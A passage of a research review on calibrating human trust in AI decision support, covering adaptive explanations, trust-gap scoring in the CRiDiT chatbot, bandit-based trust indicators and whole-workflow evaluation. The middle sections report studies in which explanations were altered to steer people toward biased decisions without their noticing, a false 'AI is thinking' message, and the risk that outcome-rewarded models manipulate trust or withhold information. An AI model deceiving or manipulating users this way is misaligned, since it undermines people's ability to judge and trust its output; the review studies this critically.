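The analysis covered 116 of the 194 people recruited, because the other 78 flew off course and did not finish in time. If some warnings made people more likely to go off course, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable. The method also requires information about whether the person or the AI is better at the current task. Okamura and Yamada could set this in a simulator, but a bank would have to estimate it.

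### Adapting to stress and workload

Fernando and colleagues propose the sensor-based adaptive explainability trust framework (AXTF), which would adapt explanations to emergency workers' estimated workload, stress and emotion. It would combine these estimates with the AI's performance using fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. For example, a workload of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as half "low" and half "medium".

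Rules then turn these categories into low, medium or high trust. One rule sets trust to low if workload is high or emotion is negative. Another sets it to high if stress is low, emotion is positive and the AI's performance score is above 0.8. The system would adjust the timing, length and detail of its explanations to match. An overloaded firefighter might hear a two-second message, and a calm one with high trust might get a full account of the route.

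Short messages for overloaded people make sense, whatever they think of the AI. The link to trust is weaker. Under the first rule, the system would treat an overloaded firefighter who accepts every suggestion without checking as having low trust, and would try to raise it.

AXTF's stated goal is to increase trust and reduce workload over time, which is different from calibrating trust. When the AI performs badly, its suggestions for restoring trust include reassuring explanations and confidence indicators. Restoring trust would be dangerous if the firefighter had good reason to doubt the AI. Fernando and colleagues list tests in simulated emergencies and safeguards against miscalibrated trust as future work.

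### Learning which support helps

A system can also ignore trust and learn from results which kind of help each person needs. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, which does this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying options and seeing how each turns out.

The more successful version of Modiste looks up similar cases that the person has already handled. It calculates how often they made mistakes with each form of support, then picks the form with the lowest error rate. It also favours forms it has rarely tried, so that it does not settle on one just because it happened to work early on.

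Eighty people took part in two experiments. In the first, people identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the combined answers of other people. The researchers had degraded some of the images so that the most useful kind of help depended on the animal. Modiste's best version led to fewer errors than any fixed policy, but the comparison covered only five people per policy and the last ten images each of them saw.

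The second experiment used 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, shown with or without an answer from an early language model. Ten people used each policy. People made fewer errors with Modiste than when working alone, but did no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants generally benefited from the language model, so personalising access to it could add little. Modiste still often learned to hide the model's answer on mathematics, where the model was weak.

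Modiste does not have to measure trust, but it cannot learn unless it gets quick feedback on whether each decision was right. Srinivasan and Thomason also object that it assumes a person will respond to the same support in the same way over time. If an analyst has just seen the fraud model make three bad errors, the analyst's past success with its advice may not predict how they will use it now.

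### Does adapting explanations manipulate people?

A system that adapts its explanations to the user's trust is meant to influence that person's decisions. It may withhold information it would show someone else, or stress one side of an argument. Critics could reasonably call this manipulation, even when the aim is to improve decisions.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) showed how well the same technique works for good and bad purposes. They trained models to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice and explanation in four tasks, such as judging someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations showed how much each piece of information had supposedly contributed to the AI's answer. An algorithm began with random contributions and adjusted them until the model predicted the decision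 the researchers wanted. The only restriction was that the explanation still had to support the AI's answer.

These explanations improved accuracy in three of the four tasks when the researchers aimed for accurate decisions. When they aimed for biased decisions, such as judging men's incomes as high and women's as low, people's decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations just as useful and transparent as real ones. Strictly defined, the altered versions were not explanations, because they contained no information about why the AI gave its answer.

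Some researchers defend steering that leaves people free to choose. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) compares it to a nudge, which presents a choice differently without removing any options. In the paper's stock-trading simulation, a robot gave reasons why prices might rise, fall or stay the same. It emphasised some of them with a higher voice, a swinging arm and lights, to move people towards the trades that an algorithm recommended.

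A later analysis sorted 51 participants into four groups. The 16 who followed the recommendations most closely earned the most. Another 11, who tended to trade against the recommendations in the first half of the session, earned the least. Fukuchi and Yamada take these differences as a sign that people kept their freedom of choice. The differences show that the robot did not force anyone, but people can follow or resist a nudge without knowing that it is one. The results also suggest that nudging people who distrust the system may have the opposite of the intended effect.

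Misleading explanations could also damage trust over time. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that a person's trust depended mostly on the current explanation, but that repeated exposure to misleading ones gradually lowered it. An organisation that slanted its explanations to win over sceptical analysts could eventually reduce its analysts' trust in the system.

Srinivasan and Thomason say that designers should tell users when an assistant is modelling their trust, and they reject any use of such modelling to misrepresent what the AI believes. Their own experiments did not fully meet that standard. The "AI is thinking" message suggested that the AI was reasoning for longer when it was not. They also told GPT-4o to give a convincing argument for each answer "even if you don't believe" it was correct, and participants saw the result as the AI's explanation. These methods may be acceptable in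 a controlled study, but a bank that used them could not claim to be honest with its analysts.

Disclosure would let analysts object to the practice, but it would not help them recognise a misleading explanation, since the people in Li and Yin's experiments could not tell altered explanations from real ones. None of these experiments tested whether the interventions still work when users know about them. Analysts who learned that low ratings bring longer explanations might give higher ratings to save time.

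A stronger safeguard is to let the user's trust affect which true information appears first, but never what the system claims. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier designs that reveal more detail on request. An adaptive system could do the same, so that an analyst who sees only the case for a warning can still ask for the case against it. This rule would allow thermal images, forced pauses and a language model's conflicting answers, but not a false "thinking" message or an argument produced only because it was likely to persuade.

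## Can a running system detect and correct misplaced trust?

Most trust-adaptive systems react when a user's trust is high or low, whether or not that level of trust is warranted. An analyst who rightly trusts an excellent fraud model would get the same counter-explanations as an analyst who wrongly trusts a poor one. To detect misplaced trust, a system also has to estimate its own trustworthiness and compare that with the user's trust.

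In September 2026, Yuntian Ding, Nicolas Herbaut and Camille Salinesi described *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), a chatbot they built that makes this comparison. During a conversation, the software updates a machine score for how trustworthy the chatbot is and a human score for how much the user trusts it, both from 0 to 1. The gap is the human score minus the machine score. A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. In either case, the software shows the user a standard warning and may also instruct the chatbot to, for example, correct its answer or explain its limits.

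### Scoring the machine

The machine score uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that separates missing evidence from evidence against a conclusion. An ordinary probability of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Dempster-Shafer theory instead divides a total "mass" of 1 among the possible conclusions and leaves some of it undecided. The mass on "trustworthy", called belief, is the lowest probability the evidence allows. Adding the undecided mass to belief gives plausibility, the highest probability the evidence allows. CRiDiT uses the midpoint between belief and plausibility as its score.

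The chatbot starts with a mass of 0.85 on "trustworthy", none on "untrustworthy" and 0.15 undecided, so its score is halfway between 0.85 and 1, or 0.925. Suppose it then makes an error of the highest severity. CRiDiT's settings turn that error into a second set of masses, shown in the table below.

The software combines the two sets by multiplying each mass in one by each mass in the other. Pairing "trustworthy" with "undecided" adds 0.85 × 0.442 = 0.376 to "trustworthy". Pairing "trustworthy" with "untrustworthy" is a contradiction, and accounts for 0.85 × 0.504 = 0.428 of the total mass. Dempster's original rule discards the contradictory mass and scales up the rest. CRiDiT uses a later rule, PCR5, which returns that mass to the two sides in the ratio 0.85 to 0.504.

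| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting masses | 0.850 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.925 |
| Severe error | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.442 | 0.275 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.752 | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.81 |
| Combined by PCR5 | 0.699 | 0.235 | 0.066 | 0.73 |

PCR5 gives the error more influence, which makes it harder for a good record to outweigh bad evidence. But the masses are guesses that Ding and colleagues chose during pilot tests to make the score behave plausibly, and did not check against data. The software also relied on a hidden observer to detect errors. Before the participant had seen the chatbot's response, the observer decided whether each event was good or bad evidence and how severe it was.

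### Scoring the person

The human score uses subjective logic, which represents a person's view as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. A base rate *a* gives the probability to assume when there is no evidence, and the score is *b* + *au*. If a person has accepted *r* answers and rejected *s*, then

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

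Someone who has accepted six answers and rejected two has a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, their score is 0.7. Uncertainty shrinks as decisions accumulate, so each new decision changes the score less. The arithmetic is the same as in the Beta model with equal weights, except that it counts the user's decisions instead of the AI's successes and failures.

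Users rate the answer's reliability and predictability, their own confidence and the importance of the task on seven-point scales, and CRiDiT forms a second opinion from these ratings. It then merges the two opinions, weighting decisions at 0.845 and ratings at 0.155, so the human score mostly reflects reliance.

CRiDiT's merging formula also inflates the score because it leaves out a correction term. Suppose the person with six acceptances and two rejections gives ratings of 5 for reliability, predictability and self-confidence, and both opinions have a base rate of 0.5. The standard formula keeps the merged base rate at 0.5 and gives a score of 0.67. CRiDiT's version raises the base rate to 0.66 and the score to 0.72. After three acceptances and no rejections, the omission would add 0.11 to the score. These errors are large for a system that reacts to gaps of 0.06 to 0.08.

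### One legal session

The published record of one session shows how the scores interact. The participant had no legal background and used the chatbot for legal tasks, where the threshold was 0.06. The table lists the steps Ding and colleagues describe.

| Step | Event | Human score | Machine score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session begins | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
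| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer introduces another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| 9 | Participant finds an inconsistency in the correction; chatbot explains | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | Participant's trust recovers | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

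The largest gap, at step 5, comes from timing. The machine score fell when the observer recorded the flaw, before the participant had seen the flawed answer, so the participant's reaction appears at step 6. A system that intervened at step 5 would be correcting someone for trusting an answer they had not read.

By the same timing, the participant's trust rose at step 4 in reaction to the flawed answer from step 3. They apparently accepted that answer, which is the kind of mistake the system should catch. The machine score had already fallen, so the system registered over-trust at step 4. It took no action at step 3, although the gap of −0.072 was still outside the threshold. The software did not record its thresholds reliably in every session, so Ding and colleagues later recalculated which steps should have counted as over-trust or under-trust.

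At step 8, the machine score rose from 0.492 to 0.730 because the observer had recorded a correction, whether or not the corrected answer was sound. The participant then found an inconsistency in that answer.

### Fifteen people and 144 steps

Fifteen people took part, five each in hiring, financial and legal scenarios. Eight of the fifteen had relevant experience. Each person completed two or three tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps. With the intended thresholds, 55 steps counted as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated. People without financial experience over-trusted on 20 of their 27 steps and were never well calibrated.

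The human score stayed the same after 16 of the 25 events that lowered the machine score. People may have missed these flaws or thought them unimportant, but the unchanged scores are weak evidence that their trust stayed the same. Under the published formula, each acceptance or rejection should shift the score at least slightly, so either some steps recorded no new decision or the software did not work exactly as described.

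The standard warning for over-trust was "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When it appeared without any other intervention, the human score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. With the under-trust message, which encouraged people to rely on the chatbot, the score stayed the same on 26 of 38 steps. It also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 well-calibrated steps, where no warning appeared. Nothing suggests that the warnings changed the score.

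The written warning in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment had a much clearer effect. It appeared just after a specific poor choice, whereas CRiDiT diagnosed a problem on 72% of steps. Continually monitoring such information can also add to a person's workload (*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, 2025), which is another reason to show it selectively.

When the chatbot also received an extra instruction, the human score changed on 19 of 21 steps, rising on 14 and falling on 5. In these cases, people were responding to a different answer as well as a warning. The observer also chose when to intervene, and 8 of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in the human score, so some of the later rises might have happened without the intervention.

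### A benchmark as a starting point

All 15 sessions began in under-trust because of how the designers set the starting scores. The machine score of 0.925 was the language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Participants' starting scores came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. An average answer of 5 out of 7 converts to a score of 0.67. Even in the hiring scenario, which had the most lenient threshold, a participant needed to average about 6.1 to begin well calibrated.

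Participants were fairly positive about the chatbot, with an average trust intention of 5.0 out of 7. The diagnosis of "under-trust" came from comparing a questionnaire with an exam result as if both measured the same thing. A high MMLU score is also weak evidence that a chatbot cites the right employment law. The diagnosis could also do harm, because the prescribed response is a message that encourages people to rely on a system they haven't yet tried.

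The questionnaire was also flawed because its items on privacy concern and risk aversion were not reverse-scored, so people who worried more received higher trust scores. Ding and colleagues suggest basing the starting machine score on performance in similar tasks, or waiting for enough evidence before making a diagnosis. Waiting seems safer when a system is new, since it may have no record on similar tasks.

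### Thresholds that did not follow the risk

The designers wanted the system to react soonest in the riskiest setting, so they set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. Legal tasks had the smallest share of steps outside the threshold, even though their threshold was the lowest.

| Scenario | Threshold | Steps outside the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.06 | 64% |
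| Financial | 0.07 | 82% |
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69% |

The gaps were smaller in the legal sessions, which outweighed the stricter threshold. Across all steps, the median gap was 0.148, far above every threshold. To react on only half the steps, the system would have needed a threshold of about 0.15.

Ding and colleagues propose basing thresholds on either the gaps seen in practice or the uncertainty in the scores. Under the first method, a system that always reacted to the largest fifth of gaps would warn a well-calibrated team as often as a careless one. Using uncertainty makes more sense, because a gap of 0.1 means little after three exchanges but could mean a lot after 300.

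A gap also doesn't show which score is wrong. Participants sometimes wrote faulty prompts, and the resulting poor answers lowered the machine score even though the chatbot wasn't to blame. If a participant noticed an error that the observer missed, only the human score fell, so a sensible reaction looked like under-trust. Ding and colleagues therefore want future versions to keep the evidence behind each score. They also suggest tasks in which people choose between options of known quality, so that a poor choice would clearly be the person's mistake.

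### Closing the gap without changing anyone's mind

CRiDiT's policy was to explain the system's limits to people who trusted it too much and to correct errors for people who trusted it too little. Ding and colleagues concluded that the two responses should be swapped. During over-trust, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases, while explanations that added background information narrowed it in only one of four.

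Corrections had this effect partly because the observer recorded every correction as good evidence, which raised the machine score all nine times. A higher score narrows an over-trust gap even if the person's trust stays the same or rises, as it did in three of the six cases. Background explanations did not count as evidence, so they could narrow the gap only by lowering the person's trust, but they raised it in three of the four cases.

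Correcting an error is still useful because it can make the chatbot deserve the trust someone already has in it, without changing that person's mind. But this depends on the correction being right, which the machine score did not measure. The person may also accept the next error just as readily.

The comparison also barely tested the original policy, which called for explanations of the system's uncertainty and limits. The observers gave only one such explanation while someone was over-trusting the system. The gap narrowed in that case, but the person's trust rose, and the observer had again recorded good evidence.

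Many of these remedies come from research on repairing trust, whereas over-trust calls for lowering it. The counter-explanations that Srinivasan and Thomason tested are a better candidate because they made people less likely to accept wrong answers when trust was high. A future version of CRiDiT could randomly choose a correction, a counter-explanation or no intervention, then check whether the gap shrinks and whether people make better decisions.

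### Measuring misplaced trust by its cost

An alternative is to skip the scores and look at results. Henrique and Santos define the trust calibration distance as the reward that a team loses by following the wrong opinions:

*D* = Σ *R*(*o*\*, *x*) − Σ *r*(*o*, *x*)

For each case *x*, *R* is the reward for the best possible opinion *o*\*, and *r* is the reward for the opinion *o* that the team followed. The distance is 0 if the team was always right. If each right decision earns one point, the distance is 12 for the cautious analyst, who gets 18 of the 30 disagreements right, and 10 for the trusting analyst.

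This measure needs no questionnaires, sensors or thresholds, and it can give more weight to serious errors. But calculating it requires knowing the right answers, so it applies only to past decisions. Unlike Guo and colleagues' measure, it also doesn't distinguish between relying on the AI too often and relying on it in the wrong cases.

### Learning whose answer to follow

To reduce the distance, Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, the kind of algorithm that Bhatt and colleagues used in Modiste. Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who doesn't know the machines' payouts has to balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. A contextual bandit also uses information about the current case, so it can learn that different choices work better in different situations.

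Here the choices are the possible answers. The context includes facts about the case, the person's and the AI's opinions where available, and the decision the person is about to make. The algorithm estimates the best answer and marks each opinion that matches it as one to trust.

One version, LinUCB, predicts the reward for each answer as a weighted sum of the facts in the context, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.70 for blocking a payment, with a bonus of 0.05, and 0.62 for releasing it, with a bonus of 0.20. It recommends releasing the payment because that total is higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.75. If releasing similar payments turns out badly, the predicted reward for releasing falls. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm gains experience. The other two versions predict rewards with a decision tree and a small neural network.

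Modiste left the person to judge the advice, whereas this indicator judges it for them.

### The endoscopy test

The most realistic of the three tests used data from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 videos of growths in the bowel and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. They diagnosed each growth twice, first without AI advice and then at least two weeks later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The correct diagnosis came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

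Henrique and Santos replayed 8,619 of these diagnoses through their algorithms, adding one point for each right diagnosis and subtracting one for each wrong one. The percentages below are calculated from these scores.

| | Score | Diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 5,229 | 80.3% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 86.6% |
| Doctors with AI | 5,979 | 84.7% |
| Indicator, decision tree | 4,380 | 75.4% |
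| Indicator, LinUCB | 6,887 | 90.0% |
| Indicator, neural network | 7,858 | 95.6% |
| Maximum | 8,619 | 100% |

The neural network cut the trust calibration distance from 2,640 to 761. The decision tree would have done worse than the doctors working alone, but it was the best of the three algorithms in a test on whether defendants would break the terms of their release. An organisation would have to find out which algorithm suits its own work before relying on any of them, and Henrique and Santos recommend doing this with earlier or simulated data.

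The doctors were already fairly good at deciding when to follow the AI. In the 1,524 cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors switched to the AI's answer 89% of the time when the AI seemed very confident and 28% of the time when it seemed very unconfident. The AI gave no reasons or confidence score. Reverberi and colleagues found that doctors judged its confidence from how steadily it showed the same diagnosis during the video, and that these judgements predicted its accuracy. A display that makes reliability easy to see may therefore achieve part of what an indicator would.

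### When the person and the AI are both wrong

The trust calibration distance counts some errors that have nothing to do with trust. In the example of 100 payments, the fraud analyst and the model agree on 70 and both get 7 of these wrong. An analyst who always knew whom to believe would get all 30 disagreements right but would still have a distance of 7, because trusting either answer on those 7 payments gives the wrong result.

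The endoscopy data contain many such cases. The scores imply that the doctors' first diagnoses were wrong about 1,695 times and the AI's about 1,158 times. If they disagreed in about 1,524 cases, they were both wrong in roughly 665. This is an estimate because the two papers count slightly different sets of cases. A doctor who always chose correctly between their first diagnosis and the AI's would have scored about 7,290, so a distance of about 1,330 would remain even with perfect trust calibration.

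The neural network's 7,858 is higher than that. Some of the difference may come from doctors who changed their minds on the second viewing, since the network also received their final diagnoses. But the network was also able to reject every opinion it was given and choose the other answer. To that extent, it was making its own diagnoses instead of calibrating trust in the two diagnosticians.

The third test, on speed dating, suggests an even simpler explanation for some of the gains, which is that the same cases kept recurring. People predicted from a profile whether someone would want to see their date again. In one group, the AI was right on 77% of 1,958 predictions, and LinUCB would have been right on 99.4%. In each of the four groups, the number of predictions was a multiple of 22 and the AI was right on exactly 17/22 of them, so everyone probably judged the same 22 profiles. An algorithm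 that learned the outcome after each prediction could have memorised the answers. A bank's payments do not repeat like this, so a bank would probably gain much less.

### Replayed data and live users

The replays leave out live users and also assume that the algorithm receives the right answer immediately after each decision. The laboratory results in the endoscopy experiment were already on file, but a hospital would have to wait for them.

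Henrique (2026) later tested the method with 500 live users in a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, and found that they performed significantly better when they could see the indicator. This is better evidence of practical value than the replays. It does not by itself show that people became better judges of the AI, because following an accurate indicator would also improve their results. They would then have to decide how far to trust the indicator, just as they had to decide how far to trust the AI.

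Any such indicator is also limited in what it can learn. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analysed systems that assign each decision to either a person or an AI. The part that assigns decisions has to identify where each is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe.

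For example, an analyst might phone a customer, recognise that someone is coaching them, and block the payment. The indicator would register only that the analyst disagrees with a usually reliable model, and might advise against the analyst's answer. The bank could add a field for recording phone calls, but experts often use cues that nobody has thought to record.

### What each approach would need at work

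| | CRiDiT | Henrique and Santos's indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the AI | Someone's judgement of each flaw or correction | Results of earlier decisions |
| Input from the user | A decision and four ratings at each step | Their opinion before they act |
| Right answers | Not required | Required soon after each decision |
| Choices for the organisation | Masses, weights, thresholds and remedies | Rewards and the learning algorithm |
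| Output | A warning, sometimes with a changed answer | Which opinions to trust, or a different answer |

CRiDiT would be hard to run in a fraud department as it stands. An analyst who handled 100 payments a day would have to give 400 ratings a day, and someone would have to watch for the model's errors. The ratings count for little in the human score, so the bank could ask for them only occasionally. It would be harder to replace the observer with software, and software that could reliably recognise the model's errors as they happened could often correct them directly, without estimating anyone's trust.

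The indicator requires less from the analyst but depends on getting complete results quickly. If the bank investigates only blocked payments, the algorithm may keep advising analysts to release payments involving a type of fraud that nobody has caught.

Some work never produces a clear result to learn from. Participants using CRiDiT's chatbot tolerated gaps in open-ended tasks such as risk analysis, but were much stricter about calculations and sources. An organisation could check a citation or a sum automatically and feed the result to either system. It would still need an expert to judge whether a risk analysis is complete, and the expert could make the same mistake as the user.

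## How should a human-AI workflow be evaluated as a whole?

Calibrating trust is worthwhile only if it improves the work. A warning that stops a fraud analyst from accepting ten wrong answers may still be a bad idea if it slows down every right decision. An analyst whose trust is perfectly calibrated may still do worse than the model alone. Workflow-level evaluation therefore measures the results of the whole sequence of human and AI steps, including time, checking and later consequences. It can start by testing whether people and AI do better together than either does alone.

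### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

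On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. For example, a bank needs to know whether the AI helps the person making a decision. If the bank could automate that decision, it also needs to know how the AI would do alone.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). For example, one team used the same set-up for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues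 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, a newer synthesis by the same researchers published in October 2026, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20.

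The losses are not inevitable. In an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order using a conventional algorithm's recommendations, and some also had help from a language model. People with both scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives (0.484), in which either a person or the language model worked alone from the algorithm's recommendation.

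Experiments may also understate the benefit of combining humans and AI because few give participants feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although that estimate could be due to chance. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain the difference in results.

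These pooled averages do not show whether calibrated trust would help. A team that does worse than its AI must have rejected some good advice, but the averages do not show whether its members trusted the AI too little or could not tell which advice was good.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Trusting an AI exactly as much as it deserves can make decisions worse if the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose a payment is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest. The analyst sees that the receiving account is new, which makes fraud four times as likely as honesty. A phone call to the customer then favours honesty by ten to one. The odds of fraud are now 4 to 10, a probability of 29%, so the analyst should release the payment.

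Suppose a fraud model flags a payment only because the account is new, which multiplies the odds of fraud by four. An analyst who has already taken the new account into account puts the odds at 4 to 10, or 29%, and the flag should not change them. An analyst who treats the flag as fresh evidence multiplies by four again, gets 16 to 10, or 62%, and blocks the payment. An analyst who also double counts but gives the model half weight multiplies by only two (the square root of four), gets 8 to 10, or 44%, and releases it, so the under-trust partly cancels the double counting.

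Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of it in which a person who ignores the shared evidence decides by the sign of

*ℓ*ₕ + *βℓ*ₐ

*ℓ*ₕ and *ℓ*ₐ are the log odds that the person and the AI each reach, and *β* is the weight the person gives the AI. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust, although it describes reliance more than an attitude. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A fully rational person would adjust both weights to account for it.

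The model divides workplaces into three regions. The person alone does best when the AI is weak and the overlap is high, the AI alone does best when it is strong enough, and the team does best in between. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone and ignores the overlap completely.

| | Full weight (*β* = 1) | Half weight (*β* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
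| Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy the AI needs before it helps, at 90% overlap | 74% | 71% |
| Accuracy at which the AI alone beats the team, at 50% overlap | 82% | 80% |

Under-trust therefore protects people from a weak AI that repeats what they know, but wastes more of what a strong AI could add. Double counting does modest harm in this example. With 90% overlap and full weight, an AI that is right 69% of the time would lower the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.3%.

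Kong and colleagues then used 2,199 answers from 315 people in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
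| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |
| Change from a simulated calibrated rule | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

When a person and the AI disagreed, the rule chose between their answers in the person's place, picking the one more likely to be right given the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. It recovered 2.6 points with GPT-4o. With Llama-3.1-8b, the paper's summary reports almost no gain, and the detailed results show a small loss. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read the weaker model's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

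Even the gain with GPT-4o is a weak argument for calibrating trust. The rule reached 87.7%, slightly less than always following the AI. It also used the AI's success rate on each question over as many as 50 attempts, which a real user would not know.

The data do not show any benefit from under-trust. By the model's formula, someone who gives the AI so little weight risks harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86%, far above either estimate. The data also rule out the strict version of the theory, in which people ignore the overlap completely. Both AI models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the sizes of these gains are weak evidence about today's systems. A stronger AI would be more likely to beat the team on its own.

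The model also suggests training the AI to supply what the person lacks, a remedy that does not involve changing the person's trust. *ComplLLM* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a language model to point out useful information that the decision-maker has not yet used.

### Scoring a sequence instead of an answer

Developers usually train AI models to produce answers that people prefer, scoring each answer separately. If *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is a score that reflects human judgement, training maximises the expected value of *r*(*x*, *y*), which does not account for what happens after the answer.

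Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose scoring the whole sequence of human and AI actions, which they call a trajectory. Training would then maximise the expected value of

Σₜ *r*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; history before *t*)

At each step *t*, *x*ₜ is the situation, *h*ₜ is what the person does and *a*ₜ is what the AI does. The history matters because the same action can affect a person who has just seen three errors differently from one who has seen none.

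Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to delete inactive accounts without saying what counts as inactive. The assistant can guess or ask. A wrong guess happens 30% of the time and takes 20 minutes to undo, so guessing adds 6 minutes on average, while asking adds 2. Someone rating only the first reply might well prefer the finished code, but asking scores better over the whole sequence, and its advantage would be larger if a wrong guess also made the developer check everything for the rest of the day.

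Chen and colleagues define complementarity at a single step, where the joint action must score higher than the person's or the AI's action alone. A workflow could fail this test at some steps and still be the best overall. For example, a question from the assistant can add nothing at the step where it is asked but improve later steps.

They also answer several objections. One is that scores for single answers are easy to obtain and reproduce, and they agree that such scores remain necessary. Another is that good teamwork is the responsibility of people who design workplaces, not those who train models. They reply that a model's behaviour affects when people check its work and what they delegate, so those who train models can't ignore teamwork. The most serious objection is about safety, since a model rewarded for later results might learn to manipulate people's trust or withhold information.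 They acknowledge this risk and treat it as a reason for more research.

The proposal grew out of a two-day workshop with 70 participants, and nobody has yet trained a system this way and tested it on a real workflow. It also does not specify what *r* should contain. For example, someone still has to decide how many minutes of checking are worth spending to prevent one error.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

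An evaluation that leaves out human checking can make an AI look far more useful than it is. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the GDPval paper gives a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model, once an expert has reviewed each output and redone the failures.

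Suppose a fraud model classifies 100 payments and gets 10 wrong. An analyst takes 5 minutes to check a payment and catches 80% of the errors in the payments they check. The model also gives each payment a confidence score, and the 30 payments with the lowest scores contain 7 of the 10 errors.

| Payments checked | Errors caught | Errors left | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The 30 least certain | 5.6 | 4.4 | 150 |
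| All 100 | 8 | 2 | 500 |

Checking the other 70 payments takes 350 more minutes and catches 2.4 more errors, or about 146 minutes per error. Checking everything is worthwhile only if an error costs the bank more than the value of about 146 minutes of work. Checking the first 30 is worthwhile if an error costs more than the value of 27 minutes of work (150 / 5.6). If errors cost less than that, the bank should not check at all.

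The confidence scores more than double the number of errors caught in 150 minutes. If they were useless, any 30 payments would contain 3 errors on average, and the reviewer would catch 2.4 errors instead of 5.6. *The Checking Problem* (2026) therefore judges tools for regulated firms by their verification burden, the share of output that a person must still inspect when starting with the least certain. If a tool reports no confidence, the reviewer cannot sort its output this way.

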